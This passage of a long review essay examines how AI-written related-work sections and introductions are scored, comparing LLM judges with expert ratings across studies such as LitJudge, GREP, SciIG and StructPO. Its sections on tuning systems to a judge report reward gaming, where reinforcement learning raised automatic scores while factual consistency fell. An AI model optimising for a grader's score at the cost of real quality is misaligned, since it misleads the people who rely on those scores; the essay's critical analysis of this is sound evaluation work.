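| The paper's own authors | 7.27 | 7.18 | 7.91 |

Gemini ranked the published sections first of five, while GPT-4o and Mistral ranked them fourth. Beger and Henneking saw no significant bias, because Mistral rated their system even more favourably than GPT-4o did. That is some evidence that GPT-4o doesn't favour its own text in particular, but several judges could still share a preference for machine writing. Since no people rated the sections, we can't tell which judge was right.

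### Judges against topic specialists

Zhao and colleagues could test this directly because they already had expert votes on survey drafts. They sampled 500 comparisons, gave them to Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, with a plain prompt listing the five questions, and measured how often it matched the experts. The judge got half credit whenever the experts had called a tie or rejected both drafts, so guessing would score about 0.5. They also measured how often Qwen3 agreed with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2.

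| Question | Judge and experts | Two experts | Two judges | Rank correlation, judge and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 0.586 | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.552 |
| Claim support | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.747 | 0.442 |
| Organisation | 0.598 | 0.639 | 0.747 | 0.467 |
| Research suggestions | 0.620 | 0.556 | 0.739 | 0.430 |
| Overall utility | 0.606 | 0.861 | 0.747 | 0.467 |

The two judges agreed with each other about three-quarters of the time but matched the experts only about 60% of the time. If each judge matched the experts 61% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree with each other only 52% of the time. They must therefore have made many of the same mistakes, so a second judge's agreement with the first is weak evidence that either is accurate.

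Zhao and colleagues conclude that judges do fairly well on coverage and worst on questions that need synthesis, such as organisation and research suggestions. The rank correlations support this, but the vote-by-vote figures suggest a different pattern. The judge agreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did on claim support, and somewhat more often on research suggestions, because the experts barely agreed with each other there. The judge fell furthest short of a second expert on overall utility and coverage. The figures for pairs of experts probably come from few votes, so the comparison is rough.

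The judge underrated human drafts, ranking them eighth of ten on all five questions, whereas experts ranked them first on all five. On overall utility, it rated human drafts 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. With these ratings, the usual Elo formula predicts that a human draft would beat one from GPT-5.2 about once in 280,000 comparisons.

Among the AI systems, though, the judge's order was almost the same as the experts'. The published ratings for overall utility give a rank correlation of 0.97 for the nine AI systems alone and 0.64 with the human drafts included. The reported 0.467 is lower still, perhaps because it uses the experts' ranking on only the 500 sampled comparisons. Either way, most of the disagreement comes from where the judge ranked the human drafts. A judge like this could help a team choose between two AI systems, but it can't show that a system writes as well as people do.

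Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge's ratings of machine writing reflected its fluency rather than its quality. They did not test this, but they could have done so by having a model rewrite the human drafts in its own style, without changing the content, and checking whether the ratings rose.

The figure of 0.467 also describes only one judge. With the same kind of plain prompt, GPT-5.4 reached 0.770 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.809, so stronger models seem to judge better. But a judge can reach a correlation of about 0.8 and still misrank the human drafts. One that ordered the nine AI systems perfectly and put the human drafts sixth would score 0.82.

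SciArena (2025), an earlier platform where people vote on answers to questions about the scientific literature, also provides votes for testing judges. Zhao and colleagues cite it as evidence that even strong models only partly match expert preferences.

### High marks for a section without sources

Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both as their main judge of writing quality in related-work sections and as one of the four models that wrote them. On a 0-to-1 scale converted from scores of 1 to 5, the published sections scored 0.525 (about 3.1 out of 5). GPT-5.5's sections scored 0.720 (about 3.9) when it wrote from the target paper alone, without sources. One of these, for *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, got full marks.

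Across the 52 set-ups, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.02 with citation recall. A weak correlation is unsurprising, because the prompt told the judge to ignore citations and recall was zero by construction for systems without a list of papers. Still, the score doesn't measure whether a section cites the right work. A broader prompt would not help much, since a judge that sees only the draft can't detect a missing paper unless it can recall the field's literature from training.

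To check GPT-5.5 as a judge, Xie and colleagues had Claude Opus and Gemini Pro score 265 sections with the same rubric. Where neither judge gave two sections a tied score, GPT-5.5 put them in the same order as Claude 95.3% of the time and as Gemini 93.4% of the time. But these untied pairs made up only 62.1% of all possible pairs of sections in the comparison with Claude and 55.1% in the comparison with Gemini. If ties counted as half an agreement, the agreement rates would be about 78% and 74%. Claude and Gemini also gave GPT-5.5's own sections nearly uniform top marks, so their scores could not show which of its set-ups wrote best.

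The team's reader study gives limited support for the judge's scores. On writing quality, the judge picked the same winner as the six students in 11 of the 17 comparisons where they had a clear majority. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six, and the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 41% to 83%. The judge agreed with the students in all five comparisons where at least three-quarters of those with a preference chose the same winner. It may well detect large differences in writing quality and miss small ones, but five comparisons are too few to be confident. Because GPT-5.5 was judging its own work, Xie and colleagues sensibly rest their claims about it on the citation measures.

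### A study in which judge and readers agreed

Yang and colleagues report much better results for their judge, MiMo-V2.5, an open model from Xiaomi. Its verdicts on survey drafts had an average kappa of 0.646 with those of human readers, close to the 0.696 among the readers. Replacing one reader with the judge lowered the panel's overall agreement only slightly, from 0.658 to 0.640, while replacing a reader with random answers lowered it to 0.246.

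On the same scale, Qwen3's match rate of 0.606 in Zhao and colleagues' test corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.2. Zhao and colleagues' experts agreed with each other on overall utility about as well as Yang and colleagues' readers did, so the difference comes from the judges or from what the readers preferred.

The judge's kappa of 0.646 could come mostly from the annotators' preference for machine-written surveys. Yang and colleagues had four annotators on each of six topics compare a human-written survey with one by their own system, without knowing which was which. The annotators preferred the machine survey in 20 of 24 overall verdicts and in all 24 on depth, and split evenly on writing quality. The kappa seems to come from these votes. If it does, and if each kind of survey appeared equally often as A and as B, a judge that always picked the machine survey would have a kappa of about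 0.67 on the overall verdict and 0.56 on the three questions combined.

A preference for machine writing therefore looks like good judgement in Yang and colleagues' study and a serious error in Zhao and colleagues' study. MiMo-V2.5 may also be a better judge than Qwen3, and Yang and colleagues' drafts may have been better than those of the older systems. Zhao and colleagues released their votes and MiMo-V2.5 is an open model, so someone could test these explanations by running it on the 500 comparisons and checking how it ranks the human drafts.

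The judge also used the same underlying model as the system that wrote the surveys. Yang and colleagues checked for favouritism with other judges, and their system also came first with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and an older MiMo model. Its rivals' ranks varied more, with AutoSurvey second, third or fourth of five depending on the judge, and LiRA last with MiMo-V2.5 but third with Gemini. A large lead seems to hold when the judge changes, but smaller differences in rank may not.

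Rubrics also reflect their designers' priorities. Yang and colleagues adapted an earlier formula and raised the weight on depth from 0.2 to 0.4 because they think AI research agents, their main intended readers, benefit most from depth. Depth is also their system's strength. They recomputed the scores with the original weights, and their system still scored highest. Any team that uses its own rubric should publish the same check.

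### Asking narrower questions

One repair is to stop asking the judge for an overall verdict. Şahinuç and colleagues built GREP, the system behind the faithfulness and positioning checks in earlier sections. It works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code handles anything countable, such as length, missing papers and the space that each paper gets.
2. For the rest, the judge answers one small question at a time and sees only the text it needs. To check the claim about Dunn, it would see one sentence from the draft and the abstract and introduction of Dunn's paper.
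3. The prompt includes a solved example of every possible answer, with the reasoning. For faithfulness there is one supported and one unsupported sentence. For positioning there are three versions of a section on the same topic: one relates the new paper to earlier work in every paragraph, one does so only at the end, and one never does.
4. The judge answers three times and the majority decides.

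Real examples of failure are hard to find, so Şahinuç and colleagues had language models write deliberately flawed examples and checked them by hand. They say they could not have included such examples in a prompt for a judge that scores whole sections, because the text would have been too long for the model's input.

Narrow questions also let a tester use different models for different jobs. In the team's trials, GPT-4o was more accurate than o3-mini on faithfulness (82% against 70%), but o3-mini was more accurate on how the draft positions the paper (100% against 94%). GREP's more expensive version therefore uses both.

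GREP's output is specific enough for a person to check. In a sample report on Şahinuç and colleagues' project page, the draft ends by crediting two papers with techniques for sharing knowledge across languages. GREP flags one of these citations, explaining that the paper presents one model for many kinds of task, including translation, and does not address sharing across languages. An author can open that paper and decide whether the objection is fair, whereas a score of 3 out of 5 would give them nothing to check.

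The method takes considerable computation because a section with 13 or 14 citations needs about 40 faithfulness judgements, and for each one the model reads the abstracts and introductions of three papers, two of them from the solved examples. The solved examples also share a weakness with the team's test items. The unsupported example is an obvious mismatch rather than an exaggerated claim, since it pairs a sentence about logical inference between texts with a paper on chatbots.

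Şahinuç and colleagues tested GREP with 16 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, ten in language processing and six in computer vision. Each expert compared two systems' drafts of the same section, picked the better one on each criterion and gave both systems feedback, usually for three rounds. The team then counted how often each automatic judge picked the same draft as the expert. These are the results for faithfulness.

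| Judge | Language processing (of 32) | Computer vision (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| GREP with GPT-4o | 25 | 13 |
| GREP with the open model Gemma 3 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 21 | 12 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 17 | 8 |
| Nemotron | 13 | 8 |

The last three are ready-made judge models. GREP's best result is 78%, but with 32 verdicts the true rate could be anywhere from 61% to 89%. DeepSeek-GRM's result is 66%, and its true rate could be between 48% and 80%. Over both fields, GREP with GPT-4o matched five more of the 50 verdicts than DeepSeek-GRM did. Şahinuç and colleagues do not claim statistical significance on any single criterion. They point to GREP's consistent lead, although it only tied with DeepSeek-GRM on following feedback in computer vision. The verdicts are also not independent, because each expert judged several successive versions of the same section.

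A bigger problem is that the comparison changes both the method and the model. The ready-made judges are all open models, while the version of GREP that beat them uses GPT-4o. With Gemma 3, GREP only tied with DeepSeek-GRM on faithfulness, though it did better on positioning. The study did not include a GPT-4o judge with a plain prompt, so GPT-4o itself could account for much of the gain. Only one expert judged each pair of drafts, so we also don't know how often a second expert would have agreed.

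I would still choose narrow questions over a single score, mainly because people can check the answers.

### Showing the judge how experts voted

Zhao and colleagues kept the overall verdict and tried to teach the judge what experts like. For every new pair of drafts, their system, LitJudge, adds up to nine examples to the prompt:

- **Similar structure.** It reduces each draft to its headings and the first sentence of each paragraph, maps how the paragraphs relate, and finds up to three past comparisons with similar maps. These guide the verdict on organisation.
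- **Similar topic.** It finds up to three past comparisons on the closest topics, to guide the verdicts on coverage and claim support.
- **Research gaps.** It adds up to three gaps or future directions from human-written drafts. The selection balances relevance with variety, so that the judge does not see the same fashionable suggestion three times.

The past comparisons include both drafts and the experts' answers. The judge then answers the five questions about the new pair.

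With Qwen3 as the judge, LitJudge raised the correlation on overall utility from 0.467 to 0.792. The largest gain was on research suggestions, from 0.430 to 0.842, and the smallest was on coverage, from 0.552 to 0.576. LitJudge also raised the correlation for GPT-5.4 from 0.770 to 0.952 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.809 to 0.976, but for Llama 4 Maverick only from 0.636 to 0.673.

About half of Qwen3's gain seems to come from having any examples at all, and the rest from selecting them carefully. A control that Zhao and colleagues ran with the same number of randomly chosen examples reached 0.634.

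The paper describes these figures as agreement with expert votes, but its table labels them rank correlations, and the starting values match the earlier rank correlations. They therefore measure how well LitJudge orders ten entries rather than how often it gets a single comparison right. The gain could come largely from correcting the rank of one entry. If the human drafts moved from eighth to first in the plain judge's published ranking and the other entries kept their order, its correlation would rise from 0.64 to 0.98. Past votes show that experts usually choose the human draft, so the judge may have learned mainly to recognise human writing. Zhao and colleagues could test this by reporting the correlation for the nine AI systems alone.

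The examples may also have revealed answers to the judge. Zhao and colleagues used one set of 500 comparisons for both calibration and evaluation, and do not explain how they kept the two apart. Several experts sometimes voted on the same pair, so the most similar past comparison could be the same pair the judge is scoring. A research gap could also come from the human draft under test. Two further checks make this less worrying. LitJudge also worked on held-out AI subfields, which made up 20% of the data, and in the biology pilot it raised the correlation on overall utility from 0.59 to 0.88. A tester who reuses the method should exclude every comparison on the same topic from the examples.

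### Tuning a system to its judge

Zhao and colleagues also propose using LitJudge to train systems to write drafts that score well. Any judge becomes less reliable when systems are built to get high scores from it.

Suppose that the judge's score $S$ is the sum of real quality $Q$ and a bias $B$, such as a liking for polished prose, and that the two are unrelated. A team writes many versions of a section and keeps the one with the highest score. If $Q$ and $B$ follow bell curves and all three are measured from their averages, the expected quality of a version with score $s$ is

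$$E[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(B)}\,s = r^2 s$$

where $r$ is the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.8, 64% of the gain in score is a real gain in quality. With 0.47, it is 22%. The published correlations are for rankings of systems, not of single drafts, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. Training is likely to do worse than picking from a fixed set, because a system can learn new ways to raise $B$ that none of the original drafts contained.

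Yang and colleagues' system revises its drafts using feedback from MiMo-V2.5, the same model that judges the finished surveys in the evaluation. A reviewer scores each draft and suggests changes, and a planner keeps revising until it accepts the result. Without the revision stage, the judge's average score fell from 8.34 to 7.89 out of 10. Part of that difference probably reflects better surveys, but the human readers never compared revised with unrevised surveys, so the size of the real improvement is unknown.

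Testing with a different judge is only a partial safeguard because judges share many preferences. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating to past votes may also reward mainstream styles and fashionable topics and discourage unusual but valuable reviews. Fresh votes from specialists on the tuned system's drafts would be a better test. A team can collect them for a small random sample and use the judge for the rest, as long as it checks that the judge still agrees with the specialists.

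Another option is to measure what a reader can do with the text. Yang and colleagues gave a coding agent one survey as its only reading and asked it to improve a neural network that solves physics equations. The network's average error was 0.015 when the agent read their system's survey and 0.065 when it read a human-written one. These results are from the best of three runs on one topic, so they are weak evidence about the surveys, but polished prose alone could not have produced them. For a related-work section, a tester could give readers only the draft and ask what the closest earlier paper achieved and what the new one does differently. Readers of a good bird section should be able to answer that Dunn's filter recovers half of the lost accuracy for three species, and that the new recogniser needs no filter.

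## Introductions scored in several ways at once

The checks described so far work best on statements about other people's papers. An introduction also explains why the problem matters, what the new team did and what it found, and the cited sources cannot confirm any of that. They cannot confirm, for example, that the bird team's recogniser reaches 80% accuracy in cities on twelve species.

| Statement in the introduction | Where a checker has to look |
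|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 90% in forests to 60% in cities | Costa's paper |
| Park managers increasingly count birds by microphone | A cited report, or general knowledge |
| We add traffic noise to forest recordings during training | The team's own methods section |
| Our recogniser reaches 80% in cities on twelve species | The team's own results |
| No one has trained a bird recogniser this way before | The rest of the literature |

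A model given only the abstract and the five sources may lack the facts in the third and fourth rows, and would then have to leave them out or guess.

### Twenty automatic measures and ten human ratings

Garg and colleagues built the SciIG benchmark from 3,900 accepted papers, 800 from the language-processing conference NAACL 2025 and 3,100 from ICLR 2025. For each paper, a model receives the title, the abstract, and the titles, abstracts and author lists of the works cited in the introduction, then writes the whole introduction in one go. The team tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, which are several generations behind the models of late 2026.

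There were seven prompts. The main one requires four paragraphs of 100 to 150 words each, on the research area, the gap, the contribution and the significance. Three others are the main prompt plus one, two or three example introductions. A step-by-step prompt instructs the model to first write and refine its own intermediate prompts.

The 30 measures consist of 20 automatic scores and 10 human ratings. GPT-4o is the LLM judge and gives scores from 0 to 1.

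| Family | Formula scores | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, BLEU, METEOR | Nothing |
| Meaning | BERTScore, BLEURT, similarity to the inputs | Nothing |
| Coverage | Key phrases of the published introduction, or of the title and abstract, that the draft shares | Main claims of the published introduction that appear in the draft |
| Faithfulness | Draft's key phrases that the title and abstract share | Whether the inputs support each claim |
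| Consistency | Draft's key phrases that the published introduction shares | Invented content and contradictions |
| Citations | Precision and recall | Whether citing sentences fit the cited papers |
| Writing | Perplexity | Grammar, flow, tone and readability |

The key-phrase scores are unreliable. A program picks the five most typical phrases of one to three words from each text and counts exact matches after reducing words to their stems, so "traffic noise" and "street noise" do not match. The scores for coverage of the published introduction and consistency with it both count matches between the same two sets of five phrases, so they should be almost equal, but for Llama on the NAACL papers they are 0.48 and 0.24. The paper's tables also swap the faithfulness and consistency figures in some places.

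### Judge and raters disagree about the prompts

Three of the paper's authors rated 80 drafts by hand, four for each of 20 papers, giving 1 to 5 stars on ten criteria. Each author took six or seven papers, and no draft had a second rater. The table compares their average ratings with the judge's average marks for Llama's drafts under three prompts.

| | No examples | Three examples | Step by step |
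|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, judge (0–1) | 0.816 | 0.809 | 0.860 |
| Faithfulness, raters (1–5) | 4.20 | 4.70 | 4.11 |
| Citation quality, judge | 0.805 | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| Citation quality, raters | 3.40 | 4.20 | 3.32 |
| Coverage, judge | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.734 |
| Coverage, raters | 4.05 | 4.50 | 3.74 |

The judge ranked the step-by-step prompt first on all three qualities, while the raters ranked it last. The raters preferred the three-example prompt on all ten of their criteria, but the judge scored it lowest on faithfulness and citation quality. A team that chose its prompt by the judge's scores would have picked the one the raters ranked last on the three qualities.

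The judge and the raters may have disagreed on coverage partly because the question was worded differently for each. The judge compared the draft with the published introduction, while the raters assessed whether the draft included the main points of the title, abstract and cited papers. This cannot explain their disagreement on faithfulness, which both assessed using the same evidence.

The step-by-step drafts may also have contained more than an introduction. The one printed in the paper opens with the model's notes on how it plans to write and labels each paragraph with its purpose. If the team left the notes and labels in when scoring, the judge would have more text in which to find the right content, and a human reader would find them annoying. They would also reveal which prompt had produced the draft to the raters, who had designed the study. The paper does not mention hiding the prompts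 from them.

The judge's averages also cover 800 papers, while the raters' cover only 20. The paper doesn't report how much the ratings varied. If the difference between two prompts typically varied by one star from paper to paper, an average difference over 20 papers would be uncertain by almost half a star either way. The 0.8-star gain in citation quality from including three examples in the prompt would then be convincing, and the 0.5-star gain in faithfulness borderline. The gap of 0.09 stars between the step-by-step prompt and the one without examples would be too small to show which was better. Garg and colleagues write that the prompt without examples beat the step-by-step one on all dimensions, but in their table the step-by-step prompt is slightly ahead on five of the ten.

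### Correlations near zero

An appendix to the paper compares the three kinds of score draft by draft, using Spearman's rank correlation on the 80 drafts that people rated.

| Quality | Raters and judge | Raters and formula | Judge and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Consistency | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Coverage | −0.15 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Citations | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.19 |
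| Writing | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.34 |

Neither the judge's scores nor the formulas' scores tracked the human ratings. The judge agreed moderately with the formulas on everything except citations, and Garg and colleagues take this as support for using it as an automatic substitute on those qualities. This is weak support, because the formulas have almost no relation to the human ratings.

Twenty papers are too few to tell whether the judge is useless or only weak, though the data are evidence against it following the raters closely. If all 80 drafts were independent, a measured correlation of 0.03 would be compatible with true values from about −0.19 to 0.25. But the drafts come in groups of four about the same paper, written from the same inputs and rated by the same person. If each group carried no more information than a single draft, the range would widen to about −0.42 to 0.47. The correct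 range lies somewhere between these two.

The low agreement may also come from the human ratings. A judge's correlation with a single rating usually can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two raters. If two raters of the same drafts would correlate at only 0.25, even a judge that scored true quality perfectly would reach only 0.5. Differences in harshness among the three raters add to the problem, because each rated different papers. Having a second person rate the same 80 drafts would show how much of the low agreement comes from the human ratings.

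### Why the marks for writing are all near 0.9

The judge's writing scores for the five models range from 0.889 to 0.900 on the NAACL papers and from 0.884 to 0.901 on the ICLR papers. A gap of 0.01 may be statistically significant over thousands of papers, but it is too small to help anyone choose a model.

The judge sees only the draft and assesses grammar, flow, tone and readability, which nearly any recent model handles well. In one experiment, Llama's introductions scored 0.9000 for writing when it had only each paper's title, and 0.9001 when it also had the abstract and the cited papers. A bird introduction with an invented accuracy figure would presumably also score about 0.9.

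Perplexity, the formula score for writing, does separate the models but seems to reward the wrong thing. It measures how well GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, can predict each word $w_i$ from the words before it:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that GPT-2's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. The benchmark treats lower values as better, so Llama's drafts from titles alone (14.6) rated better than its drafts from the full inputs (18.5). Generic sentences about an important and growing field are easier to predict than the names and numbers of a real study, so a low score can reflect generic writing.

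### Contributions that the models never saw

Llama, prompted without examples, received the study's lowest human rating, 3.30, for how well it summarised the contributions. Garg and colleagues look closely at one paper, which tests how well language models pick key phrases for a document without training examples. Its published introduction includes three research questions that none of the drafts contained, because they do not appear in the title, the abstract or the cited papers. The raters called the omission understandable but still lowered the drafts' consistency scores.

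A low score in such a case reflects the inputs as much as the writer. Another complaint, that the contributions paragraph looked "more like a conclusion", arose because the main prompt had asked for a last paragraph on significance and potential impact, which is roughly what a conclusion contains.

The team then gave GPT-5.1 the whole paper except its introduction. The new draft recovered the three questions, summarised the method correctly and used the results. This is a single case, and the team changed the model as well as the inputs, so it does not show how much the extra text helped.

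Garg and colleagues justify their short inputs partly by cost and partly by arguing that methods and results are usually unavailable when someone writes an introduction. The second reason is weak, since most authors know their results by then. In *LECTOR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead give the model the methods, results, analysis and citation list, arguing that an introduction has to rest on the evidence in the rest of the paper. Their system first draws a graph of the paper's reasoning, in which every conclusion depends on two premises, and then writes the introduction from the graph. They built a dataset of 10,200 *Nature Communications* papers for the task. Training a small model improved the quality of its graphs by 26.7%, but the consistency of its introductions with the paper by only 3.3%.

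Full inputs let a checker mark the draft down for what it leaves out. They also supply the evidence for its statements about method and results.

### Checking a draft's claims against the published introduction

The published introduction also gives evidence of what the team did. In *Towards AI-assisted Academic Writing*, Liebling, Kane and colleagues (2025) used published introductions to test a system that writes introductions from a full manuscript and its references. The system asks a language model which paragraphs are new relative to each cited abstract, summarises those paragraphs, and combines the summary with older and recent references.

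They ran it on 14 economics papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, and the average ROUGE score was 29.9. A language model then extracted three to five claims from each generated introduction, 52 in all, and judged whether the original introduction entailed each one. It accepted 47, or 90%. With 52 claims, the true rate could be from about 79% to 96%. No person checked the verdicts.

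Like other support rates, this one doesn't account for what a draft leaves out. It can also count a true claim about a result as unsupported if that result appears only later in the paper.

The entailment score did flag one important mistake. One paper studies how moving to a new place affects people's incomes, using a 1973 volcanic eruption that forced families off the Westman Islands. The generated paragraph presents the paper as a study of natural disasters and economic development, but the eruption was only a way to find people who had not chosen to move. The paragraph scored 0.28, compared with 0.98 for a good paragraph about another paper. A check against the cited sources could miss the error, because every sentence about disasters might be true.

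*ReasFlow* (2026), which describes a system for research in applied mathematics, also counts claims, and its faithfulness score is the share of them that have support. Three judge models scored the system's introductions higher than GPT-4o's, by 24.6% on one combined measure. But the test covered only three papers, so it is weak evidence about how the system would do on others.

### Blinded comparisons

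*ChatGPT-4 and Human Researchers Are Equal in Writing Scientific Introduction Sections* (Sikander, Baker and colleagues, 2023) is a randomised comparison of introductions by GPT-4 with published ones. GPT-4 wrote introductions for 18 recent articles from the medical journal *eClinicalMedicine*, given only the aim of each study. Eight assessors, each with a medical degree, a doctorate and at least four first-author papers, rated the introductions without knowing who had written them. Three assessors saw each pair. The assessors preferred GPT-4's version in 32 of 54 assessments and the human one in 18, with no preference in 4.

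The study only weakly supports the claim in its title that the two are equal. Assessors agreed almost exactly as often as they would by chance, with kappas of 0.06 for publishability, −0.01 for readability and 0.08 for content. Ratings this noisy can hide a real difference. The team chose its sample size by assuming that scores on the ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1. With a standard deviation of 2, the same formula gives about 69 introductions per group instead of 18. The preference for GPT-4, which the team reports as significant, is also uncertain, since coin flips would split 50 votes at least as unevenly as 32 to 18 about one time in fifteen.

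The setup also left much of an introduction's job untested. The researchers deleted the references from the published versions because GPT-4 supplied none, so nobody could check whether the sources supported the text. The GPT-4 version was judged too superficial in 13 assessments and the human version in one. The human version was judged too detailed in 21 assessments and the GPT-4 version in 9. GPT-4 may have won some votes because it had no details to include.

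Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Academic Writing Workflows for Introduction Generation via Struct-Aware Policy Learning*, trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, with a method called StructPO and compared its introductions with GPT-5.1's for 30 papers. Three language-processing researchers read each paper's abstract and the two introductions, unlabelled and in random order. The majority preferred the StructPO-trained model's introduction for 16 of the 30 papers, and the model received 50 of the 90 votes overall.

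Zhang and colleagues published every vote, so anyone can calculate how much the readers agreed. They were unanimous on 6 of the 30 papers, and three people choosing at random would be unanimous on about 7 or 8. Kappa is about −0.08. The vote is therefore no evidence that either system writes better, and it doesn't show that they are equally good. The readers chose between two fluent drafts by "holistic" quality, so each could value different things. They might have agreed more if asked about particular faults, such as stating the wrong contribution.

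### Recognising machine writing

Recognizing who wrote a draft is separate from judging its quality. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, tested only whether readers could recognize how a text was written. They took introductions from 30 articles on medical simulation and made four more versions of each with GPT-4o, ranging from a light edit to a text written from the title. Five researchers in the field each read one version per article and sorted it into one of the five categories. Blinding worked, at least in this study, since they were right 19% of the time and guessing would give 20%. When a text was purely human or purely machine-written and they labeled it as entirely one or the other, they were right in only 8 of 31 cases.

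A reader who knows what to look for can do much better. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two open models write introductions for 76 published linguistics papers. The models received the paper's content and the works cited in the original introduction. A student from outside the project was briefed on how the originals and the models' versions tend to differ, then read 60 originals and 60 of Claude's versions one at a time and classified 108 of the 120 correctly. However, there was only one reader, and the briefing drew on the same set of papers.

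The differences are in the rhetorical moves that John Swales described. A program based on GPT-5.5 labelled the moves in every introduction, nearly as accurately as two trained students. Of the human authors, 28% left out a whole move, while the models nearly always made all three. When the original didn't claim that the topic was important, or didn't state a gap, the models usually did. Some human introductions opened with the new study itself, but no generated one did. Giving the models definitions of the moves made their introductions even more uniform, and the student recognised all 30 written that way.

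A uniform introduction may still be good, since many reviewers would welcome a clear statement of the gap. Sadallah and colleagues did not ask anyone which version was better, but their finding matters for scoring because a rubric that gives a point for each move will favour the models over many published authors.

### When the automatic scores reward one template

In StructPO, Zhang and colleagues train a model on such a rubric, adding together four automatic scores that each run up to 1. For the structure score, they divide every introduction into background, problem, method and contributions, in that order, and a classifier measures the share of sentences that are in the right part. Two other scores measure different kinds of similarity to the published introduction, and the fourth measures how well the length matches a target. A separate LLM judge rates five qualities from 1 to 5.

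| Writer | Automatic total (of 4) | Judge's average (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| StructPO, 7 billion parameters | 3.417 | 3.188 |
| StructPO, 32 billion parameters | 3.422 | 3.818 |
| GPT-4o | 3.124 | 3.371 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.334 | 3.847 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.072 | 3.702 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.368 | 3.834 |

The 7-billion-parameter model ranks above every commercial system on the automatic total but last in the judge's scores. Its lead on the automatic total is unsurprising because it was trained on close versions of those scores. GPT-5.5 ranks below the much older GPT-4o only because of the length score, without which it would lead by 2.59 to 2.38. The judge's marks for factual consistency barely separate the commercial models, which all scored at least 4.97 out of 5, with GPT-4o first.

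Another of the team's experiments shows more clearly that automatic scores can improve while factual consistency gets worse. Standard reinforcement learning on the automatic scores raised the small model's similarity to the published text from 0.885 to 0.921 and its structure score from 0.832 to 0.986, while the judge's mark for factual consistency fell from 4.42 to 2.26.

The structure score also lacks a human baseline. In Sadallah and colleagues' linguistics papers, two-thirds of the human introductions returned to an earlier move, most often to review more literature after first stating the gap. The StructPO template does not allow for this. Running the classifier on the published introductions of the 1,176 test papers would show whether a score near 1 indicates good writing or only adherence to the template.
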